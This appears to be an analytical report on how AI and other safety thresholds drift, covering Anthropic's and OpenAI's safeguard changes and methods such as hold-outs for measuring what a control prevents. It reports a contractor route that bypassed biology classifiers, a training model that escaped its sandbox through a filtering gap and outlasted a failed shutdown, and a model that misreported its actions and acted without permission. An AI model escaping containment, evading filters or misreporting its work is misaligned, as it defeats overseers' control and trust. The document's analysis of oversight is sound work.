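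Saying "nothing there" more often when targets are rare can be the right response. Suppose an X-ray shows a shape that is five times as likely in a bag with a weapon as in a bag without one. If half of all bags contain weapons, the chance that this one does is 83%. If one bag in a hundred does, the chance is about 5%. To make as few errors as possible, a screener should stop the bag in the first case and pass it in the second. But if missing a weapon is 100 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, the screener should stop it in both cases. People don't seem to adjust fully for how bad a miss would be. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports experiments in which viewers missed fewer of the more dangerous hazards, but still missed more of them when hazards were rare.

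The effect doesn't appear in every study. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, possibly because the task was easy. When the effect does appear, it is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare ones, but they also produced more false alarms. Airports insert images of weapons into screeners' work for a similar reason.

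### When the idea of a threat expands

Rarity can also make people stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

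Levari and colleagues tried to prevent this shift by warning one group that blue dots would become rarer and telling others to stay consistent. They offered some of those told to stay consistent a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent participants. All of these groups still changed their answers, though the bonus seems to have made the change smaller. When blue dots became more common instead, participants called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue. By analogy, a reviewer who has just reviewed many serious attacks might let borderline requests pass.

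The same thing happened with harder judgements. In an experiment with 48 students, threatening faces became rare for only some of them, and those students began to see threats in milder faces. Another 84 students acted as an ethics board, approving or rejecting 240 short research proposals. One of the ambiguous proposals was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and they became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

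Categories such as "blue" or "incident" have no exact boundary, and a safety team may have good reasons to raise its standards once the worst problems are gone. But if the team doesn't notice that its standards have changed, it can misread its own incident counts. Suppose serious incidents fall from 100 a year to 20, but reviewers start to log 60 minor events that they used to ignore. The total falls only to 80, and managers may tighten a control that has worked well.

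### Why the two effects can both be true

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the direction of the prevalence effect depends largely on whether people learn if each answer was right. They reduced the share of targets from 50% to 10% in two experiments, one with the coloured dots and one with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended the test to visual search and compared blocks in which 80% of the displays contained a target with blocks in which 20% did.

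| Experiment | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Dots: Lyu and colleagues, 51 people | Called fewer dots blue | Called more dots blue |
| Shapes: Lyu and colleagues, 48 people | Called fewer shapes rounded | Called more shapes rounded, unless they had just done the version with feedback |
| Finding a T among Ls: Cox, 106 people with feedback and 98 without | Missed more targets | Gave more false alarms, with no reliable change in misses |

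Lyu and colleagues suggest that people track how often they say yes and how often they are wrong. Without feedback, people notice that they are saying yes less often, suspect that they have become too cautious, and say yes to more of the ambiguous cases. With feedback, they see that most of their errors are now false alarms, because most cases are harmless, and they say yes less often. Feedback doesn't explain everything, since fingerprint examiners in another study missed more matches with feedback but didn't shift in either direction without it.

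This account may also apply to radiologists, even though nobody tells them at once whether they were right. A follow-up examination can reveal a false alarm within weeks, while a missed cancer may take a year or more to come to light. If the errors they hear about are mostly false alarms, they have a reason to become less willing to report a doubtful case. This is an inference from the experiments, as Lyu and colleagues did not test delayed or incomplete feedback, though they recommend testing it.

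Managers seldom choose a policy, and when they do, they may rely on a written description of the danger. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared choices based on description with choices based on experience. They gave 100 students choices such as a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. When students read the odds, 36% took the gamble. When they had to learn the odds by sampling outcomes, 72% took it, partly because many drew only a few samples and rarely or never saw the large loss. Similarly, when judging the same filter, an operator who has lived through five quiet years may give a rare catastrophe too little weight, while a board member who has just read a detailed scenario of one may give it too much.

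### Vivid events and the growth of rules

Fear after a recent disaster can lead people to take a greater risk. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. Other researchers later argued that road deaths had risen mainly in the Northeast and that stress was a more likely cause than the switch to driving.

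Flood insurance gives clearer evidence of how such reactions fade. The economist Justin Gallagher (2014) followed insurance purchases in flooded American communities. The number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, but the effect faded and was gone after about nine years. The risk of a flood had not necessarily changed in that time. People who set safety thresholds in this way would tighten them after an incident and loosen them as their reaction faded.

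However, if organisations write each reaction to an accident into a rule, they might never loosen a threshold again. Andrew Rae and colleagues (2018) use the term "safety clutter" for procedures that accumulate without making work safer, and argue that it is easier to add such a procedure than to remove one. One reason, an experiment suggests, may be that people overlook the option of repealing a rule even when nobody opposes repeal. Gabrielle Adams and colleagues (2021) asked people to stabilise a Lego structure and charged them for every brick they added. The best solution was to remove a brick, but only 41% did so unprompted, compared with 61% of those reminded that removing bricks was free.

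The evidence that safety rules are seldom repealed doesn't justify how confidently people say it. Much of it consists of examples, and counterexamples are easy to find. The American airport rule on shoes, for instance, ended after 19 years. Martin Schulz (1998) tested a related claim, that rules lead to more rules, on the written rules of an American university. He found that the university created new rules more slowly as the number of existing rules grew. The total still increased, but without the runaway growth that critics of bureaucracy had predicted.

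### Who complains

The people who set a threshold also hear much more from the users it interrupts than from the people it protects. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the lower cut-off stopped 139 more harmful sessions than the higher one and interrupted about 4,700 more harmless ones. If one interrupted user in a hundred complains, the operator receives about 47 more complaints. The intended victims of the 139 harmful sessions don't write in, because they don't know that anything happened. The complaints are evidence of how much the filter disrupts harmless use, but the operator would receive just as many if the filter had stopped no attacks.

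Voters show a similar imbalance. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who want to be re-elected have little reason to spend money on preparation, because nobody sees the damage it prevents.

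The imbalance can also favour stricter controls. Patients injured by a new drug can blame the agency that approved it, but usually nobody can identify the patients a rejected drug would have saved. Drug regulators therefore have a reason to be too strict. Similar pressure reduced protection in Japan, which suspended its whooping cough vaccine because the vaccine itself was the suspected cause of the visible deaths. For an AI filter, the direction may change suddenly after a well-publicised incident, when the complaints come from victims, journalists and politicians instead of blocked users.

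### Safety committees and transcript reviewers

The ethics-board experiment comes closest to the work of a safety committee, but its participants were students who decided alone, in quick succession, with no consequences for anyone. Real committees discuss cases, keep written criteria and may meet only a few times a year, so an effect that develops over hundreds of rapid decisions could be much weaker in them. The near-miss results probably apply better to real committees, because some of the participants worked for NASA and the task was to judge a project by its outcome, as managers do. Discussion might correct individual errors, but if every member has seen the same record of few incidents, discussion may only make them more confident.

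Reviewing AI transcripts is closer to the search and classification experiments. Reviewers who never learn whether their decisions were right might gradually flag milder material as serious attacks become rare. Those who hear about their errors mainly through users' appeals might instead miss more attacks. These predictions come from experiments with dots, letters and X-rays, and may not hold for transcripts. A reviewer can reread a conversation, ask a colleague or look up the policy, whereas each dot stayed on the screen for half a second.

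Changing a filter's threshold also changes what its reviewers see. In the example of a million sessions, about 47% of those flagged at the higher threshold were harmful, compared with about 14% at the lower one. The same reviewers could therefore judge the same borderline session differently after the change. If engineers then used the reviewers' decisions to measure the new threshold's accuracy, they would attribute part of the shift in the reviewers' judgment to the filter. Mixing the same old cases into the reviewers' work before and after the change would show whether their standard had shifted.

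Developers increasingly use language models for this work, as Anthropic did when Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. A model that judges each transcript with no memory of the others can't react to how rare recent attacks were. Its training or instructions may still lead it to expect a certain rate of attacks, and a model that reads many transcripts in one session could be influenced by their order.

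## How AI developers have changed their safeguards

Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI loosened some safeguards, tightened others, and in one case found that a safeguard had been off for months. To justify loosening safeguards, they publicly cited better classifiers and better-behaved models, and neither cited a lack of incidents. However, they published little about the harm their safeguards had missed.

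### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries. Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answered them instead, an arrangement Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and requests for such help are hard to distinguish from those of honest researchers. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and those who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise filter, but this would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months.

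Anthropic deliberately gave the launch filter a very wide safety margin, so it blocked many requests that were probably harmless. It even stopped people from asking Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower filter, which it had produced in four steps.

1. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked content from allowed content, and described harmless uses in detail.
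2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Developers wrote new training data based on the rules and retrained the classifier.
4. They checked that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful biology and on research that could serve both good and harmful purposes.

In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85%. The company did not give a miss rate for before or after the change, and the word "generally" could describe very different miss rates.

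The 85% figure doesn't show whether the new filter still catches harmful requests. Suppose the old filter diverted 100,000 biology requests a week, 50 of them harmful, and the new one diverts 15,000. The cut is 85% whether those 15,000 include all 50 harmful requests or none. An outsider also can't tell from this figure how much of the change came from a more precise classifier and how much from a looser cut-off.

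Anthropic was in a good position to test what the new classifier would allow, because the launch filter had blocked nearly every biology request and its log would have covered almost the full range that users sent. Staff could have run the new classifier on those requests and asked experts to read a sample of the ones it would now allow. A developer who starts with a narrow filter and wants to loosen it further has fewer blocked requests to study. Anthropic's log would still omit people who never tried because they had heard that Fable 5 blocked biology.

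There is a good case for the change even without a miss rate. The newly allowed questions are mostly about health, education and clinical work, where an answer gives little help to a weapon builder. Fable 5 still falls back to Opus 5 for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers have to wait for a separate programme for trusted users. The best objection is that detailed exceptions for harmless uses show attackers what to imitate, since Anthropic itself says that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. But the filter still blocks most real research, so an attacker would have to pass off weapons work as something a patient, a student or a doctor might ask, which is harder than disguising it as research.

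A summer without a catastrophe could not have shown whether the change was worthwhile. Suppose, hypothetically, that the change gives a million more useful answers a month, each worth $1 to the user, and that the feared catastrophe would cost $10 billion. The change is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the monthly chance of catastrophe. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 months, or 2,500 years, without a catastrophe to rule out a monthly risk of that size. Anthropic therefore had to rely on evidence about the classifier, which makes the missing figure more important.

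Anthropic expects its cybersecurity filter to keep blocking high-risk work such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until the company can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. This condition depends on who the users are, so a year without attacks would not meet it.

### What OpenAI relaxed in ChatGPT

In mid-October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would become less restrictive. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* quotes his explanation that the company had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He wrote that OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He promised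 more control over the chatbot's personality within weeks, and erotica for verified adults around December.

Altman's statement could mean that the restrictions themselves reduced the harm, which would be a reason to keep them, just as a low number of whooping cough cases is a reason to keep vaccinating. It could also mean that OpenAI solved the problem in some other way, for instance by training the model to respond better, in which case the restrictions might no longer be necessary. His mention of new tools suggests the second meaning, but he gave no figures in the passages Axios quotes.

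OpenAI published figures about two weeks later in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes work with more than 170 clinicians to improve how the model responds to people in distress. The table shows the reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's published scores for its automated tests.

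| Subject of the conversation | Real traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 42% | 94% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5. Every measure improved, which is good evidence that the model's responses got better. But pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI warned that error rates in its deliberately difficult tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

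These figures measure what the chatbot wrote, not the number of incidents, and OpenAI published nothing with them about what happened to the users afterwards. The estimates from real traffic also depend on how well the company finds the relevant conversations. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to achieve useful recall, but it did not state the recall.

Suppose ChatGPT gives 1,000 bad responses a week and OpenAI's system detects half of them. An update that cuts the detected ones by 65% reduces them from 500 to 175. If the other 500 stay the same, the total falls by only about a third, to 675. The number of undetected responses could well fall by less than the number of detected ones, because OpenAI uses the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance. If the guides leave out a sign of distress, both the training and the tracking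 could miss it.

The figures also describe the model before most of the promised loosening of restrictions. OpenAI labelled the version in one test "gpt-5-oct-3", which suggests it dates from October 3, before Altman's announcement. The figures could support a decision to try looser restrictions, but OpenAI would have had to measure again to learn whether the looser version was as safe.

OpenAI did not launch the most prominent part of the plan, the "adult mode". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes two delays, then an indefinite postponement in March 2026. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decided. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026),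 an automatically generated summary, reports another worry, that errors in checking users' ages could expose millions of minors to explicit content. These were forecasts of harm from a feature that nobody had used yet. OpenAI also had business reasons, since it was refocusing on other products, according to TechSpot. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and the old limits on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

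The rest of the promise is harder to verify. "Most cases" doesn't specify any topics or a refusal rate, so nobody outside the company can check how fully the company carried it out.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) mentions parental controls that the company introduced in September 2025. It also announces a feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support, and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It gives no new figures for bad responses, but OpenAI did report that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 0.15% of them still had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated in October 2025, that would be more than 1.3 million people a week.

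The same update reported that a California court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, and that lawyers planned to file more. Lawsuits are an incomplete record of harm, and a claim does not prove that the chatbot caused an injury. But people can sue long after the conversations took place, so OpenAI was still receiving some of the evidence about the old restrictions when it decided to relax them.

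Outsiders can test the product themselves. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Such a test can show that a safeguard fails, but testers need the company's traffic data to calculate how often real teenagers encounter the failure.

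### Eleven months without a biology filter

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from people paid through outside vendors to converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people produced about 133 million of these exchanges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the traffic carried a marker meant only for internal use. The marker turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent flagged exchanges to a reviewer.

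Anthropic left it to vendors to vet the people on these platforms, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. The company acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor by applying for a red-teaming role. Most of the 50,000 people on the platforms could hold open-ended conversations with a model, rather than just choose between prepared answers.

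After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both good and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

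The episode was a poor substitute for a deliberate hold-out, for several reasons. An operator could be tempted to treat it as one because the filter was off and apparently nothing happened, which seems to show what would happen if requests that are usually blocked were allowed.

**The users were a selected group.** Contractors were doing paid work, often on assigned tasks, and a vendor knew who they were. Members of the public who want to misuse a model can choose their own questions and may be anonymous. Attackers also had no reason to look for the gap, because even Anthropic didn't know about it.

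Nobody was recording incidents at the time, but the raw transcripts survived, so the company could search them later. Reviewers could find suspicious text this way, but they could not question the contractors or watch what they did next, so they could not tell whether anyone had used the answers to cause harm.

Sonnet 5 made the first selection, and staff read at most 92 transcripts out of 133 million exchanges, so the result depends almost entirely on what the model flagged. The Next Web gives no estimate of how many harmful transcripts the model missed. If Anthropic knew how many red-team conversations had sought dangerous biological information, it could estimate the miss rate from the share of them that Sonnet 5 flagged. An attacker who hides the purpose of a question would still be harder to spot than a tester hired to ask for something harmful.

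The red-teaming label could also hide misuse, since an attacker with a red-teaming job would have had an excuse to ask dangerous questions. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and all 30 were harmless, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been misuse at the 95% confidence level.

The number of exchanges makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Misuse depends on the person, and the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. With no misusers found among 50,000 people, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 50,000, or 0.006%. At that rate, a public service with 100 million users could have up to 6,000 misusers. If the review caught only half of misusers, the limit would double to 12,000. Both limits assume that the public is no more likely to misuse the service than the contractors were.

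Despite the result, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low, the next step up. Its report that month had not considered the contractor platforms. The correction concerns existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that such unknown issues deserved the most concern.

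A gap of this kind lowers recall, but tests of the classifier can't detect the loss. If a tenth of harmful requests bypass a filter that catches 99% of those it examines, it stops only about 89% of all harmful requests. Testers who attack the filter will still measure 99%. Thezvi suspects that someone who claims to have got past such classifiers may have found a route that avoids them.

Another route on the same platforms was a flaw that a few contractors exploited to obtain an access key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable, with no blocking by the biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The route had been open for several weeks, so most of the delay was in detecting it.

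### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the public internet. Its task was to search the web, but OpenAI had routed its traffic to a stored copy. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of domain names (website addresses) and used a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming.

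OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, as expected, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. A record of detected incidents would show that the monitoring worked but omit the failed shutdown.

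OpenAI had good reason to pause so much work after one event, and doing so was not the kind of overreaction that makes thresholds oscillate. It had assumed that the model had no access at all, rather than estimating that escapes were rare. A single escape was enough to refute that assumption, which no number of training runs without an escape could have proved. The escape also put every other run that used the same restrictions in doubt. OpenAI therefore had much more reason to stop work than a company that learns of one more fraudulent refund.

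The pause had conditions for ending, which made it less likely to become permanent by default. Training resumed in offline environments on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI replaced a filter that had to recognise forbidden connections with an environment that has no live connection. This makes training safer without requiring a better cut-off, but models may learn less about using the real web.

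OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence of Astra's hacking abilities as reasons for strengthening monitoring and containment that year, so it is impossible to tell how strongly the company would have reacted to the break-in alone. In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, so that decision did not depend on harm after release. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission.

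Anthropic also tightened its safeguards after its transcript search found the intrusions. It began monitoring more of its own agents and asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Nobody had meant to turn the filter off in the contractor gap either.

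### What outsiders can check

In these cases, the companies tightened safeguards after something went wrong or a model did badly in tests, and loosened them after reporting an improvement. That is better than loosening them after every period without incidents. But in both of the main decisions to loosen safeguards, the company also mentioned users frustrated by the old safeguard. Complaints may have influenced when the companies looked for an improvement, even if the complaints did not decide the result.

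A few public cases can't show whether thresholds are drifting. Companies have reasons to announce large changes that users will notice, but they can move a threshold slightly after a quarter with few incidents without telling anyone. Drift consists of small changes like these, so it could be common and still be missing from the public record.

Rewording a rule can also loosen it. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic believes its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. A more precise definition can be an improvement, and thezvi accepts that companies must be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But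 he argues that they should need much stronger reasons to do so when a model is about to cross the line.

Companies mostly publish the misuse they caught. Anthropic's September 2026 collection of cases includes attempts at biological misuse, and the company told the Associated Press (2026) that it had blocked each malicious activity it identified. The number it failed to identify is unknown. Only one of the published cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and in that case someone used a model's outputs without permission to train another model. This gives little support to the new biology filter, because the cases end in August 2026, the month Anthropic narrowed the filter, and so cover at most a few weeks of its use.

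Independent reviewers have seen more than the public, but under restrictions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the part of the August report about models that act against their developers' intentions, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review did not cover biological weapons, so it did not independently check the contractor gap or the biology filter.

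Anthropic also used its model Mythos 5 to check a draft of the same section for omissions, giving it access to internal messages, documents and code. The model's review described the draft as largely faithful, but criticized Anthropic for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still withheld the incident. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, can now demand an outside review of these reports, but had not done so when the August report came out.

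## Ways to learn what a control prevents

An incident record contains little evidence about the harm a control prevents, so an operator who wants to know has to gather new evidence. The most direct methods do the most harm, and the table starts with the riskiest. It uses three quantities from the formula for recorded incidents: N is the number of harmful attempts, r is the control's recall, and h is the chance that an attempt causes harm if it gets through.

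| Method | Extra cases released | What it helps to estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | A small share of those normally blocked | N, r and h, if outcomes come to light | Harms too rare to turn up in the sample |
| Comparing strict and lenient reviewers | None beyond what lenient reviewers already allow | Harm among the cases on which reviewers differ | Cases that every reviewer blocks |
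| Trials in an isolated setting | None, unless the isolation fails | Whether a blocked request would have produced useful help | What the user would have done with it |
| Expert review of blocked cases | None | The share of blocks that look malicious | h |
| Silent parallel settings | None | How many decisions a new threshold would change | Whether the changes would be right |
| Planted test cases | None | r for the planted threats | N and h |

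### Releasing a random few

Stripe, an online payments company, gives each payment a fraud score and blocks those that score too high. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Manapat reports that when Stripe's engineers trained a new model a year after the first, with the same method and the same amount of data, it did much worse. The old model had been blocking fraud all year, so the new one learned from data that no longer showed what fraud looks like when nobody stops it. Manapat did not think that changes in fraudsters' behavior explained so large a drop.

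Stripe's remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked and wait for cardholders to dispute the fraudulent ones. Since one payment in 20 gets through, each one counts 20 times in the analysis. Suppose 1,000 payments score above the cut-off, Stripe releases 50 of them, and 35 prove fraudulent. The estimated number of frauds among the 1,000 is

35 × 20 = 700

A different random 50 would have given a different answer. The standard error of a 70% share in a sample of 50 is

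√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true number of frauds is probably between 570 and 830. To halve that range, Stripe would have to release 200 payments instead of 50 and accept about 140 frauds instead of 35.

Manapat uses invented figures to show how to calculate the filter's recall from the same data. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below the cut-off, and 10,000 of those are fraudulent. Stripe releases 5,000 of the other 100,000, and 4,000 prove fraudulent, which implies 80,000 frauds above the cut-off. The model therefore identifies 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Because the hold-out lets 4,000 of those through, the service actually stops 76,000, or 84%.

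Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and it works here because the hold-out gives every blocked payment some chance of release.

Releasing 5% of payments at every score is wasteful, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and Stripe learns little from releasing it. Stripe therefore releases more payments just above the cut-off and very few at the top, and weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. Manapat illustrates this with four payments.

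| Score | Chance of release | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

At a cut-off of 50, the filter blocks payments with a total weight of nine, of which five is fraud, and its recall is five-sixths. At 62, it blocks only the fraud and recall is unchanged, so the looser cut-off is better in this example. Four payments are too few to justify changing a threshold, but with millions of them the same arithmetic can compare any number of cut-offs, including looser ones that the company has never used. The company couldn't make these comparisons from past data without a hold-out.

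Very small release rates make estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment has a weight of 10,000. The company's estimates of recall jumped whenever such a payment entered or left its 90-day window. The weighting also assumes that cases are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat recommends releasing or blocking a whole checkout session together. An AI developer would have another reason to group repeated attempts. If each blocked request had a separate 5% chance of release, an attacker who sent the same request 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting it through.

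This method suits card fraud because cardholders notice and report it, usually within weeks. A developer who let blocked requests through to an AI model would see the model's answers but might never learn what people did with them.

### How large a hold-out should be

Liley and colleagues suggested a hold-out as one way to update a medical risk score without mistaking the effect of treatment for a low risk. Doctors would treat a random group of patients without seeing the score, and analysts would fit the next version to that group. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large the group should be. People in the hold-out lose the benefit of the score, but if the hold-out is too small, everyone else gets a bad one. With n people held out of a population of M, the total harm is

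k₁n + k₂(n)(M − n)

Here k₁ is the average harm to a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average harm to a person whose doctor uses a score fitted to n people. Suppose k₂(n) equals c + a/n, so that it falls towards a floor c as the data grow. The total is then smallest at

n ≈ √(aM / (k₁ − c))

A population 100 times as large therefore needs a hold-out only ten times as large. The best hold-out size also shrinks as going without the score becomes more dangerous (higher k₁).

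Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best hold-out was about 10,271 women, or 2.6%. A more flexible calculation gave 13,313, with almost the same number of expected cases (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They advise erring on the large side, because total harm can rise much faster when the hold-out is too small than when it is too large. Judging by their average rates, the women held out would have between 15 and 35 more cases than if their doctors had used the score. The researchers did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data designed to resemble it.

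The calculation assumes that k₁ is finite. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without the score, k₁ is in effect infinite, and there should be no hold-out. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) add, in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, that if patients could come to direct harm, a hold-out may be wrong even when all of them have volunteered. Volunteers also differ from other patients, so a score fitted to them may be less accurate for everyone else. Holding out whole hospitals chosen at random lets each doctor treat all their patients alike, but it makes the quality of care depend on where people live.

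Consent is an even weaker defence for withholding an AI filter than for withholding a patient's risk score. The patient bears the risk of going without the score, but the victim of a cyberattack never had a chance to refuse.

A hold-out is dangerous and uninformative when the possible harm is catastrophic. Suppose that one in a million blocked requests would lead to a disaster costing $10 billion. Releasing 1,000 of them has an expected cost of $10 million, and 99.9% of the time none leads to a disaster. In that case, by the rule of three, the operator can rule out only rates above 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the true rate. Hold-outs suit losses that are small, fairly common and reversible, such as a fraudulent payment that a bank can refund or a spam message that reaches an inbox. Hold-outs also have to be deliberate, unlike the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where nobody had chosen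 the users at random or was recording outcomes.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Human reviewers differ in strictness, so an operator can learn what a stricter control would prevent by comparing approvals they already make. Suppose an AI company randomly assigns 10,000 applications for access to a restricted model to each of two reviewers. The strict reviewer approves 9,000 people, of whom 10 later misuse the model. The lenient reviewer approves 9,500, of whom 30 misuse it. The 500 extra approvals led to 20 more misusers, which suggests a misuse rate of 4% among borderline applicants, far above the 0.1% among people the strict reviewer approved. Given chance variation, the true borderline rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6.5%.

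The subtraction relies on three assumptions. The company must assign applications at random, because otherwise the lenient reviewer may have received worse ones. Reviewers must affect misuse only by approving or rejecting people, which would be false if the lenient reviewer also monitored approved users less closely. The lenient reviewer must also approve everyone the strict one would approve, a condition called monotonicity.

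Monotonicity can easily fail. At the extreme, the two reviewers might reject entirely different people, one for weak credentials and the other for vague research plans. The lenient reviewer would then approve all 1,000 applicants whom the strict one would reject, and reject 500 whom the strict one would approve. If those 500 were harmless, the 20 extra misusers came from 1,000 people instead of 500, so the true rate is 2%.

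*Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to this kind of study, describes one way to check monotonicity. Under that assumption, two reviewers with the same approval rate must make the same decisions, so their cases should turn out equally well on average. If one reviewer's approvals lead to far more misuse than the other's, and chance can't explain the gap, the assumption is wrong. Another common check is to look at subgroups. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), which studies how a firm picks job applicants for interviews, found that a more lenient screener raised the chances of applicants of every race, sex and education level it examined. This check is weaker because screeners could still disagree about individuals within each group.

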